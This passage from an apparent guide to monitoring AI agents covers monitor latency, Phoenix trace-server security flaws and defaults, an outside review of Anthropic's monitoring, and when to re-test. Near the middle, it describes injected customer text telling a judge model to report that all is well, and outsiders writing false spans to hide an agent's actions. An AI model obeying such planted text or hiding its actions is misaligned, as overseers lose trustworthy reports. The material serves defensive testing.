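These problems may not produce an error message. The simplest protection is to save a few dozen runs with known faults, send them through the monitor after each update and compare the alarms with the previous ones.

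The monitor also slows the agent down, and an average can hide the longest delays. In the slowest 5% of 491 steps, the code that prepares the numbers for Dubey's monitor took more than 1,045 microseconds, over one and a half times its median. That is still negligible next to a model call. A judge model that blocks each step can add a significant delay, particularly if delays grow as they pass between agents, as they seemed to in ChatDev. The shop should time whole runs with the monitor on and off, including during its busiest hour.

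### Who can reach the trace server

A trace server holds copies of prompts, tool results and customer records, so its security matters as much as the original database's. If outsiders can also write to it, they could add false spans and hide what an agent did.

Whether Phoenix restricts access depends on its settings. Arize added logins, access keys and user roles in September 2024 (Arize, 2024). They were still optional in July 2026, when Arize's *OAuth2 Authorization Server* (2026) described a new browser login that applies when authentication is enabled. A developer who starts the server for a quick test and later connects it to live runs may never have turned authentication on.

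Enabling logins in Phoenix did not turn on every other protection. By default, Phoenix did not store login tokens in secure cookies, according to a copy of its documentation on the website Glama. Unless the operator listed trusted addresses, the server also had no protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send unwanted commands. Defaults can change between versions, so the operator has to check those in the version they install.

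Some weaknesses were in Phoenix's code. NewReleases' *github Arize-ai/phoenix arize-phoenix-v14.15.0* (2026) lists an April fix for a function that tested a model provider's credentials without requiring a login. Flaws of this type can let an outsider make the server send requests to other machines, including ones on the company's private network. In May, Arize fixed a flaw that could let user-supplied text reach private parts of the program. Phoenix can also store encrypted access keys for a company's model providers, which gives attackers another reason to target it.

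Since June, Phoenix has included an AI agent called PXI that reads traces and can edit prompts and checks. It needs a person's approval before it changes anything, and an operator can turn it off. But traces contain text from customers and web pages, and some of that text could be written to mislead PXI or any judge model that reads it. A sensible acceptance test would include a run in which a customer's message contains an instruction for the monitor to report that all is well.

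Grafana Labs describes an AI monitoring product with a stricter default, which rejects any request that doesn't identify the customer whose data it concerns. Whatever the product, the shop can test it by trying to open the trace server from an outside network without a password.

### Published claims and outside review

A tool's feature list doesn't show how well it finds faults. Arize's release notes for May to July 2026 describe new charts, search functions and ways to write checks, but give no recall or false-alarm rate for detecting agent faults. That is understandable for a general tool, since the rates depend on the agent and the checks each customer writes. Customers with labelled runs can use Phoenix's functions to calculate precision and recall themselves.

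An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. It covers tests of the automated monitoring and the monitoring's important limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of the report containing this appendix in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

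An outside review like this can't replace a test of the monitor. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

A buyer who can't test a monitor before signing a contract should ask for the cases it missed. The most useful details are how many runs people labelled, how many of those had raised no alarm, and whether the runs came from an agent like the buyer's.

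### When to test again

Dubey's transfer test suggests treating a monitor as new whenever the agent's model changes. Smaller changes need only some of the tests:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent's model, prompt or randomness setting | New baseline and thresholds, then a silent trial |
| A tool or the format of its results | The comparison with the tool's own records, and the injected faults for that tool |
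| The recording library, collector or field names | The check for missing tool calls and the missing-data alarms |
| The monitor, the judge model or its instructions | The saved runs with known faults, and a sample of healthy ones |
| The kinds of request customers make | A new labelled sample, and the thresholds if the rates have moved |

The fourth row takes little work, because the shop can replay the saved runs without running the agent again. Those runs are much less useful for the first row, because they record how the old agent behaved. Until the shop has enough healthy runs from the new agent, a person or a fixed check should approve each payment, as during the first trial.
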